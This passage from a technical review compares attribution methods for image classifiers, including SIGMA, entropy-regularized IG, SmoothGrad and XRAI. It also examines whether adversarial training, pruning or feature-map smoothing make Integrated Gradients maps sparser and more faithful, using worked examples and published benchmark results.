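Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, start at the photograph and let the path find its own end. Each step of their method, SIGMA, works as follows:

1. Draw +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, and scale this pattern down to a small perturbation.
2. Run the classifier on the image with the pattern added and with it subtracted. The difference between the two class probabilities shows which direction lowers the probability.
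3. Move the image a little in that direction.
4. Compute the gradient at the new image, rescale it so that its values add up to the drop in probability, and add it to the map.

The process stops when the class probability falls below 1%. At that point the picture looks noisy but people can still recognise it. The map is

A_i = Σ_k g_{k,i} · (f(x_{k−1}) − f(x_k)) / Σ_j g_{k,j},

where x_k is the image after step k, g_k its gradient and f the class probability. The experiments averaged seven random paths per photograph.

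SIGMA uses the noisy image at the end of its path as the baseline, so nobody has to choose one. That image is very close to the photograph, and the attributions add up to the difference between the two images' probabilities. They therefore describe how noise can destroy the prediction, whereas attributions from a black baseline describe what the object adds to an empty picture.

The rescaling also causes trouble because a gradient's entries can have different signs, so their sum can be close to zero or negative. If the gradient is (3, −2.9) and the probability falls by 0.1, the step adds (3, −2.9) to the map. If the gradient is (3, −3.1), the same fall adds (−3, 3.1), which reverses both of the gradient's signs. For the edge detector x₂ − x₁, the gradient's entries always sum to zero, so the formula is undefined. Completeness holds whenever the sum isn't zero, but only because the rescaling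 enforces it. Linearity fails, and interchangeable pixels get equal attributions only on average over many random paths.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, SIGMA scored best on the softmax information curve for three convolutional networks. It scored 0.60 on ResNet50, against 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.56 against 0.55 on MobileNetV2. On a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.75. SIGMA averages seven paths, which smooths its maps, while Integrated Gradients used a single path in this comparison, so the averaging may account for part of SIGMA's gains.

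In 94% of lung scans, the strongest pixel of the Integrated Gradients map lay inside the region that radiologists had marked, compared with 58% for SIGMA. But SIGMA had the better information curve, 0.76 against 0.72. On baggage X-rays, SIGMA did better on both measures, with 58% against 23% for the strongest pixel and 0.62 against 0.60 for the information curve.

### Entropy-Regularized IG: a more even division

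Myana and colleagues keep the straight path and change how each step's rise in the score is divided. IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG) puts the squared gradients through a softmax first:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ).

Pixel i gets w_i times the change in the score on that step. These weights are the most even ones possible for a given weighted average of the squared gradients. The temperature τ sets how even they are. When τ is close to zero, the pixel with the largest gradient gets the whole change, and when τ is very large, all pixels get equal shares. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 after testing values from 0.001 to 1,000.

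The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. Sensitivity (b) fails because a pixel that the classifier ignores has a gradient of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the pixel still gets a positive weight. For example, suppose an image has 100 pixels, the score equals x₁, pixel 1 is white and the baseline is black. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to pixel 1, for a Gini index of 0.99. With τ = 3, ERIG attributes only 0.014 to pixel 1 and 0.010 to each of the other 99 pixels, which lowers the index to 0.004 even though the classifier uses only pixel 1.

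This map can still look sparse when drawn if the software sets the lowest value to black, because the constant floor of 0.010 then disappears and only pixel 1 shows. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, exp(g²/τ) is about 1 + g²/τ, so each step adds a constant floor plus an amount proportional to the squared gradient. Without the floor, each step ranks the pixels in the same order as IDGI does, which would explain why the two methods score so similarly on most networks. The table gives Myana and colleagues' results for ResNet101. SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and the last column gives the overlap with the object's outline.

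| Method | Gini index | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| Guided IG | 0.80 | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 |
| IDGI | 0.83 | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.75 | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

The two sparsest methods, IDGI and Guided IG, have the best and worst deletion scores respectively, so sparsity is a poor guide to fidelity here. Overlap is also a poor guide, because the test rescales each map from 0 to 1 and averages over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, so a few very strong pixels can push all the others below the lowest threshold. If an object has 100 pixels and a map gives one of them 1 and the rest 0.04, the overlap is 0.01 at every threshold, although the map marks the whole object.

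Across six networks and three fidelity measures, ERIG outscored the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44%. Myana and colleagues also plotted the scores of individual images and found that the middle halves of the distributions overlapped substantially. They attribute this to the fact that the measures depend only on rank, so methods with very different magnitudes and noise can score alike. The overlap doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, because some photographs are harder than others for every method. Comparing the methods image by image would be a better test.

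The reported gains in stability are far larger. Under small random changes to the image, the ERIG map for ResNet101 changed by 0.000086, against 0.010 for IDGI and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients. But neither this measure nor the paper's noise score, the negative logarithm of the estimated noise variance, adjusts for the magnitude of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by ten raises the noise score by 2 without changing the picture, and a perfectly even map would get the best noise score. In the paper's experiments, the noise score kept improving as τ grew, while insertion and overlap peaked and then fell. Myana and colleagues therefore warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

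Their signed variant gives the weights the sign of the gradient, so contributions whose sign changes along the path cancel. On a vision transformer, this raised the overlap with the object from 0.120 to 0.184 but lowered the insertion score from 0.693 to 0.412. On all six networks, the maps became more plausible but did worse on insertion, which tests the classifier's output.

### Pooling over noisy copies and over segments

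SmoothGrad works with any attribution method M. It adds random noise ε to the photograph n times, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j M(x + ε_j).

SmoothGrad averages out speckle that changes from one noisy copy of the image to the next. Myana and colleagues note that, for plain gradients and Gaussian noise, the average gradient over the copies estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score at x is the mean score of the noisy copies around x. SmoothGrad therefore explains the smoothed network, which may behave differently from the original classifier.

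Smoothing can give attribution to a relevant pixel that Integrated Gradients leaves blank. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) with pixel values of 1 and 0.99, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0.99), although the score depends on both pixels. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, pixel 1 has the smaller value in nearly half of the noisy copies, and the average map is about (0.44, 0.49). The Gini index drops from 0.5 to 0.03, and the map is more faithful when tested by removing pixels. The attributions now add up to the average score of the copies, 0.94, instead of the original image's score, 0.99.

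Noise can also give attribution to a pixel that doesn't matter. If the score is x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.05) and the image is (1, 0), pixel 2 contributes nothing, and Integrated Gradients gives it zero. In about 31% of the noisy copies, pixel 2 exceeds 0.05, so SmoothGrad gives it an average attribution of 0.20.

On all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad produced less sparse maps than Integrated Gradients, and they overlapped better with the object but had a worse insertion score. Because SmoothGrad averaged plain gradients, this comparison does not separate the effect of pooling from that of the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the path methods themselves. On Inception v2, it raised the agreement of Integrated Gradients with human annotations from 0.655 to 0.773, and that of Guided IG from 0.712 to 0.776. This nearly eliminated the advantage of Guided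 IG, and they conclude that SmoothGrad and Guided IG probably remove the same noise. On the retina photographs, SmoothGrad lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.833 to 0.637, and they suggest that sparser maps may suit such images better.

XRAI divides the photograph into segments, adds up the attributions in each and ranks whole segments. Suppose the score is 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₄, all four pixels are white and the baseline is black, so the map is (3, −3, 0, 2). If pixels 1 and 2 form one segment and pixels 3 and 4 the other, the sums are 0 and 2. Spreading each sum evenly over its segment gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The Gini index rises from 0.31 to 0.5, but the new map assigns zero to pixels 1 and 2, which affect the score, and a positive value to pixel 3, which does not. The segmentation also determines the outlines in an XRAI map, so a clean silhouette is no evidence that the classifier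 uses the object's shape.

XRAI made a much larger difference than the change of path. Adding it to Integrated Gradients on Inception v2 raised the area under the softmax information curve from 0.499 to 0.736. Guided IG with 40 anchors reached 0.551 alone and 0.752 when combined with XRAI. But this curve favors compact segments because they compress better than scattered pixels, so compactness could account for part of the gain. The paper that introduced XRAI also introduced the curve. A fair control would rank the same segments at random or by brightness.

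### The 2026 results side by side

None of the three 2026 studies includes another's method in its main comparisons. The only methods all three tested are Integrated Gradients and Guided IG, each with a black baseline and 200 steps.

| Study | Network | Measure | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectral Integrated Gradients* | InceptionV3 | Insertion | 0.307 | 0.379 | 0.426 |
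| *Spectral Integrated Gradients* | InceptionV3 | Deletion | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Henry and colleagues | InceptionV3 | Information curve | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | Insertion | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.489 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | Deletion | 0.388 | 0.577 | 0.327 |

The studies disagree about Guided IG. It beat Integrated Gradients on deletion on all three ImageNet networks in the spectral study but lost on all six that Myana and colleagues tested. Even on InceptionV3, which two of the studies tested, it won on insertion in one and lost on the information curve in the other. The studies use different networks, measures and test procedures. The difference in procedure shows in Guided IG's deletion scores, which are about 0.05 to 0.08 in one study and 0.56 to 0.84 in another. Henry and colleagues plot their information curve against the fraction of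 pixels revealed, not against information content, so their values aren't comparable with those of Kapishnikov and colleagues.

Each study's own method did best in most of its comparisons, which is weak evidence when the method's inventors also chose its settings. A good result in a competitor's study is stronger evidence. IDGI has such a result, because Myana and colleagues found that it beat Integrated Gradients on both insertion and deletion on all six networks. The evidence for Guided IG is mixed. On insertion, it beat Integrated Gradients on all three ImageNet networks in the spectral study, but on only two of the six networks in Myana and colleagues' study. The deletion results also conflict.

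One test in the study by Myana and colleagues is less open to the objection about tidiness. It uses FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic pictures of birds assembled from known parts. The evaluator deletes one part at a time, records how far the logit falls, and compares the ranking of the parts by these falls with their ranking by total attribution. The altered pictures are the same for every method, so a speckled map can't gain or lose from artificial edges. The table shows the published scores converted to average rank correlations, where 0 means no relation.

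| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Guided IG | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| IDGI | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ERIG | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Guided IG did clearly worse than Integrated Gradients on both convolutional networks. SmoothGrad and ERIG did much better than Integrated Gradients on the transformer, which suggests that their smoother maps can sometimes be more faithful at the scale of a wing or a beak. ERIG's result needs one more control, a completely even map scored on the same birds, to show how much of the 0.53 comes from area alone. If ERIG's raw map is close to constant, its total for each part mostly measures the part's area, and this could raise the score because larger parts may well matter more to the classifier.

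## Training that makes maps sparser, and whether they become more faithful

Training changes the classifier itself, whereas changing the path or pooling the pixels changes only the map. The new classifier may depend on fewer pixels, so its sparser map may be correct.

### Sparse weights give sparse maps

The clearest case is a model with one layer, which adds up the pixels with weights w and passes the sum through a function A, such as the logistic curve. At any point on the path, the gradient for pixel i is w_i times the slope of A at that point. The slope is the same for all pixels, so it doesn't affect how they share the score. Chalasani and colleagues derive a closed form from this:

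IG_i(x) = (F(x) − F(x′)) · w_i(x_i − x′_i) / Σ_j w_j(x_j − x′_j).

The fraction is pixel i's share of the change in the weighted sum. With weights of (3, 0.1, 0), a black baseline and three white pixels, the sum rises by 3.1, and the shares are 97%, 3% and 0%. If A is the logistic curve, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.957, and the attributions are 0.442, 0.015 and 0. Painting each pixel black on its own lowers the score by 0.432, 0.004 and 0. The map is sparse because the weights are, and it is faithful. Pixel 3 has a weight of zero, so the model ignores it in every image.

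The displacements can also make the map sparse. If all three weights are 1 and the pixel values are 1, 0.033 and 0, the shares are again 97%, 3% and 0, even though brightening pixel 3 would raise the score as fast as brightening pixel 1. Comparing two models on the same images with the same baseline keeps the displacements fixed, so in one-layer models any difference in the Gini index comes from the weights.

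### Why adversarial training should shrink weak weights

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an altered copy that raises the model's loss as much as possible, while no pixel changes by more than a small bound ε. In a one-layer model with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the worst alteration shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that hurts most. With weights of (3, 0.1, 0), it moves the weighted sum by 3.1ε towards the wrong class. In general it moves the sum by ε times ‖w‖₁, the total of the absolute weights, so the training loss becomes

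g(ε‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x)),

where g is an increasing function such as ln(1 + e^z). A large weight now has a cost, because it gives the attacker more to work with, and the model has to gain enough from the pixel to make up for it.

Chalasani and colleagues make this precise for a single step of training. They first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The strength s of a feature is then the average of y times its value, counted as positive if the weight has the correct sign. If the feature is independent of the others within each class, the expected change in the size of its weight is at most

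c · (s − ε),

where c is the average slope of the loss. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.02 has a bound of −0.08c, so its weight shrinks on average. A feature of strength 0.5 has a bound of 0.4c, so its weight can grow. In ordinary training ε is 0, and even the weak feature's weight can grow.

The theorem describes one training step, not the final weights. It also extends to groups of features, if each group is independent of all other features within each class. Pixels rarely meet this condition, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly the same.

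An ordinary ℓ1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, also shrinks weights, but it is added outside the loss function g and shrinks them with the same strength throughout training. Because the adversarial term is inside g, its shrinking effect weakens as the model's errors decrease. Chalasani and colleagues therefore expect the strongest pruning early in training.

In a linear model, sparser weights make the map sparser but not more faithful. Suppose ordinary training gives the model weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and adversarial training gives it (3, 0, 0, 0). For four white pixels and a black baseline, the maps equal the weights, so the Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.75. In both maps, every attribution equals the drop in the score when that pixel alone turns black, so each map is exact for the model it describes.

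### Beyond one layer

In a deep network, changing each pixel by at most ε can raise the loss by up to roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss, so adversarial training discourages large gradients. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite width and vanishing ε. Among the classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, adversarial training then selects one that balances its complexity against the average ℓ1 norm of its input gradients. The paper's experiments confirm that adversarial training lowers this norm.

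Halving every gradient lowers the norm but leaves the Gini index unchanged, so a lower norm does not always mean a sparser map. An ℓ1 penalty produces sparsity when features can substitute for each other. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, and a linear model needs an average margin of 1. It can use weights of (2, 0), which sum to 2, or about (1.11, 1.11), which sum to 2.22. The ℓ1 penalty favours the first option, while a penalty on the squared weights favours the second, at 2.47 against 4. The model with weights (2, 0) does not use pixel 2, so its map should leave that pixel blank, even though pixel 2 also indicates the class.

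The theorem concerns gradients at the image itself. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at dimmer versions of the image along the path, where adversarial training does not directly constrain the network. For deep networks, the evidence that adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients maps sparser therefore comes from experiments.

### The gains in sparsity

Chalasani and colleagues trained each model in three ways: normally, adversarially, and with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and logistic regression for two tabular datasets, one on mushrooms and one on spam emails. The table gives the average gain in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, both relative to normal training.

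| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the tabular data, where the models have one layer, the ℓ1 penalty did nearly as well as adversarial training, as the closed form would suggest. On images it did far worse, probably because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. Setting one of the filter's weights to zero doesn't disconnect any particular pixel, so sparse weights in a deep network don't necessarily produce a sparse map.

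The two methods reduce accuracy by different amounts in the table, so single rows are hard to compare. Chalasani and colleagues also varied ε and the penalty strength, and adversarial training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, most clearly on images.

The gain of 0.06 on MNIST is larger than it looks. If a black baseline forces 80% of the attributions to zero, a gain of 0.06 over all pixels corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 among the remaining pixels. On the same assumption, the ℓ1 penalty's gain of 0.004 corresponds to only 0.02.

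These experiments measured sparsity and accuracy but not faithfulness. A deep network's map could become sparser in two ways. The network may have stopped using weak pixels, as in the one-layer theory, or its gradients may have become less erratic along the path, leaving less speckle at pixels that never mattered much. The second change would make the map more faithful even if the network used the same pixels as before. Both changes would raise the Gini index, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

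### Pruning

Pruning makes a network's weights sparse directly, by deleting some of them. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, measured both the sparsity and the faithfulness of the resulting maps. They used a ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and pruned in rounds:

1. Train the network.
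2. Delete the smallest weights across all layers.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values before training.
4. Train again, and repeat with more weights deleted.

Accuracy hardly suffered. It was 84.2% for the full network, 85.6% with 30% of the weights gone and 84.0% with 70% gone.

Integrated Gradients maps were sparser than plain gradient maps at every level of pruning. This is partly expected, because only Integrated Gradients multiplies by the displacement. The sparsity of its maps, measured by the Gini index, peaked when about 20% of the weights were pruned. Faithfulness was measured as the area over the ROAD curve (AOPC) with the top-ranked pixels removed first. It stayed largely unchanged up to 20% pruning, rose beyond 30% and was highest at 50% to 70%.

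The sparsest maps were no more faithful than those of the full network, and the most faithful maps came from heavily pruned networks, whose maps looked noisier again. Suwal and colleagues report in their abstract that the sparsity of these maps declined, but in their results that it plateaued. Either way, the maps became more faithful without becoming sparser. Plain gradients, by contrast, were most faithful at about 20% pruning, so the effect of pruning depends on the attribution method as well as the network.

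Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, compared pruning with adversarial training on traffic signs. They trained VGG-16 networks on LISA (American signs) and GTSRB (German signs). Either before or after training, they deleted 19% of the weights by size within layers, 20% by size across the whole network, or 10% as whole filters layer by layer. The table gives the change in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps relative to normal training.

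| Training | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Pruned within layers before training | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pruned across the network before training | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Filters pruned before training | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Any of the three after training | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

Neither approach made the maps noticeably sparser. For adversarial training, this contradicts the results of Chalasani and colleagues. The traffic-sign paper attributes the difference to the low resolution of its images. That can't be the whole reason, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, and adversarial training raised the Gini index on both. A weak attack doesn't explain it either, because when ε was raised to 0.1, the maps looked sparser but their Gini index was still 0.03 below that of normal training. The disagreement remains unexplained, but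 it shows that adversarial training does not reliably produce sparser maps.

Pruning did better on the ROAD curves. When the evaluators removed the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, accuracy on LISA fell faster for most of the pruned networks than for the normally or adversarially trained ones. It fell fastest for the network pruned as a whole and then retrained, although that network's Gini index was 0.01 lower than with normal training. On GTSRB, the curves for the pruned and normal networks overlapped, and the adversarially trained network did worst.

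Suwal and colleagues conclude from the traffic-sign results that pruning makes maps both clearer and more faithful, and that the Gini index does not capture visible improvements, such as a sharper outline of a pedestrian. But a sharper outline is only evidence that the maps are more plausible. The ROAD results, if right, are better evidence that a map can become more faithful without becoming sparser.

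### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a change to the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map A with a small Gaussian filter G, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the original:

A + Conv(G(A)).

The blur suppresses rapid changes between neighbouring positions inside the network. It is present during training and affects the network's predictions, unlike a blur applied to a finished map.

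The experiment compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the filter. For each dataset, it used 1,000 test images that the networks from all three kinds of training classified correctly. The networks were a small convolutional one for Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual one for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. The last column is the area over the ROAD curve, where higher is better.

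| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 89.9% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with filter | 80.3% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, with filter | 80.8% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, normal | 96.3% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
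| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| ImageNette, with filter | 66.6% | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, sparsity rose by 0.06, the same as Chalasani and colleagues found with the same ε of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 times the bound Chalasani and colleagues used. Sparsity rose only slightly more (0.10 against 0.081), while accuracy fell by about 10 points instead of 0.57.

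ROAD scores, which measure faithfulness, rose along with sparsity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but not on Fashion-MNIST. The sizes of the changes didn't match either. On ImageNette, the Gini index rose by 0.03 and the ROAD score by 0.07. The largest gain in sparsity in the study was for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, where the Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 while the ROAD score fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21.

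Bhusal and colleagues say that the filter keeps faithfulness on a par with adversarial training alone. This somewhat overstates the result for Integrated Gradients, because the filter lowered its score on two of the three datasets and left it unchanged on the third. The filter did help plain gradients on ImageNette, raising their score from 0.13 to 0.19.

The filter was meant mainly to make the maps more stable. Adversarial training alone made them change less under random noise, and adding the filter reduced the change further. But adversarial training did worse than normal training on relative output stability. This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits for small alterations to the image that leave the prediction the same, and lower scores are better. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the score was 7.26 with normal training, 9.19 with adversarial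 training, and 8.56 with adversarial training and the filter.

That measure may be unfair to adversarially trained networks, because they are trained to keep their outputs steady. Suppose the same alteration changes a normal network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, and changes a robust network's map by 5% and its logits by 0.2. The ratios of map change to logit change are 0.20 and 0.25, so the robust network looks less stable although its map changed half as much.

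In a survey, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information rose from 2.08 with normal training to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. Some participants called the adversarial maps sharper but incomplete. These ratings measure plausibility, which can mislead, since participants put more trust in the networks with clearer maps even though those networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the survey's two datasets.

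These three studies of faithfulness share several authors and all rely on ROAD, so they are not independent. Their networks also differ, with the unpruned ResNet-18 in the pruning study reaching 84% on ImageNette and the normally trained one in the smoothing study reaching 96%.

### Comparing scores from two models

A ROAD score depends on the model as well as the map, so a higher score after retraining doesn't show that the map is better at ranking pixels by their importance to the retrained model.

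Suppose two linear models each score an image of three white pixels, and a test paints the pixels black in order of attribution. Model A has weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and model B has weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so both start with a score of 1. A perfect map of model A ranks the pixels from largest weight to smallest. The cumulative drops in score are 0, 0.40, 0.75 and 1, which average to an AOPC of 0.54. A flawed map of model B that swaps the last two pixels gives drops of 0, 0.80, 0.85 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.66. The flawed map gets the higher AOPC because model B puts most of its weight on one pixel.

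If adversarial training or pruning makes a model rely on fewer pixels, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) should rise even if the maps are no more accurate than before.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses the problem by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model. In the example, these limits are 0.46 and 0.54 for model A, and 0.31 and 0.69 for model B. After rescaling, the perfect map scores 1 and the flawed one 0.93, which is the correct order. The paper found that the limits differ even between networks that share an architecture and training data but have different random seeds, and it warns that earlier comparisons across models may need rechecking. This warning applies to the comparisons between normal, pruned and adversarially trained networks.

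A failing model can also make its map look unfaithful. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) measured AOPC on medical images and found that it collapsed at high levels of pruning by weight size, about when predictions did. With random pruning, AOPC approached zero soon after pruning began, which the paper takes as a sign that the marked regions no longer matched the model's decisions. But if the model already gives the class a low score, that score can't fall much further, so AOPC would be near zero with any map.

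Random maps scored on the same model are a simpler control than the exact limits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, used them with an attribution method designed for transformers. For each of 2,000 images, it subtracted the insertion score of a random map from that of the real one. The difference was 0.20 for the original network and 0.32 for the same network after further training, with no weights removed. Retraining alone can therefore change the result considerably, so a pruned and retrained network needs to be compared with an unpruned network given the same extra training.

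The conclusion also depended on how the researchers corrected for differences between the networks. When they retrained the pruned networks to imitate the original, the maps' advantage over random maps rose by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. When they instead divided the insertion score by the network's confidence in the intact image, the pruned networks scored lower than the original.

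Bhusal and colleagues avoided one of these problems by using only images that all three networks classified correctly, so every ROAD curve started from the same accuracy. The curves can still fall at different rates because removing pixels, whichever they are, lowers some networks' accuracy more than others'. Removing pixels in random order for each network would show how much of the difference this explains.

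Integrated Gradients had a higher ROAD score than plain gradients on all nine networks in their table, for instance 0.42 against 0.20 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.49 against 0.23 on the adversarially trained one. This is evidence that Integrated Gradients ranks pixels better than plain gradients under that test, whether or not the network was adversarially trained. Its lead grew with adversarial training from 0.22 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.20 to 0.27 on ImageNette, but stayed at 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST.

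A clean map of a retrained network can't replace a noisy map of the original either. In the linear example, suppose the original model has weights of (3, 1, 1, 1) and the retrained model has weights of (3, 0, 0, 0). Someone who used the retrained model's map to explain the original would conclude that the last three pixels had no effect, although together they supply half of the original's score. An organisation that wants the sparser explanation has to deploy the retrained model and accept its accuracy.

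Even for the retrained model, the ROAD scores in the pruning and smoothing studies mainly test the bright part of the map. To check the blank part, an evaluator would have to alter only the pixels with attributions near zero.
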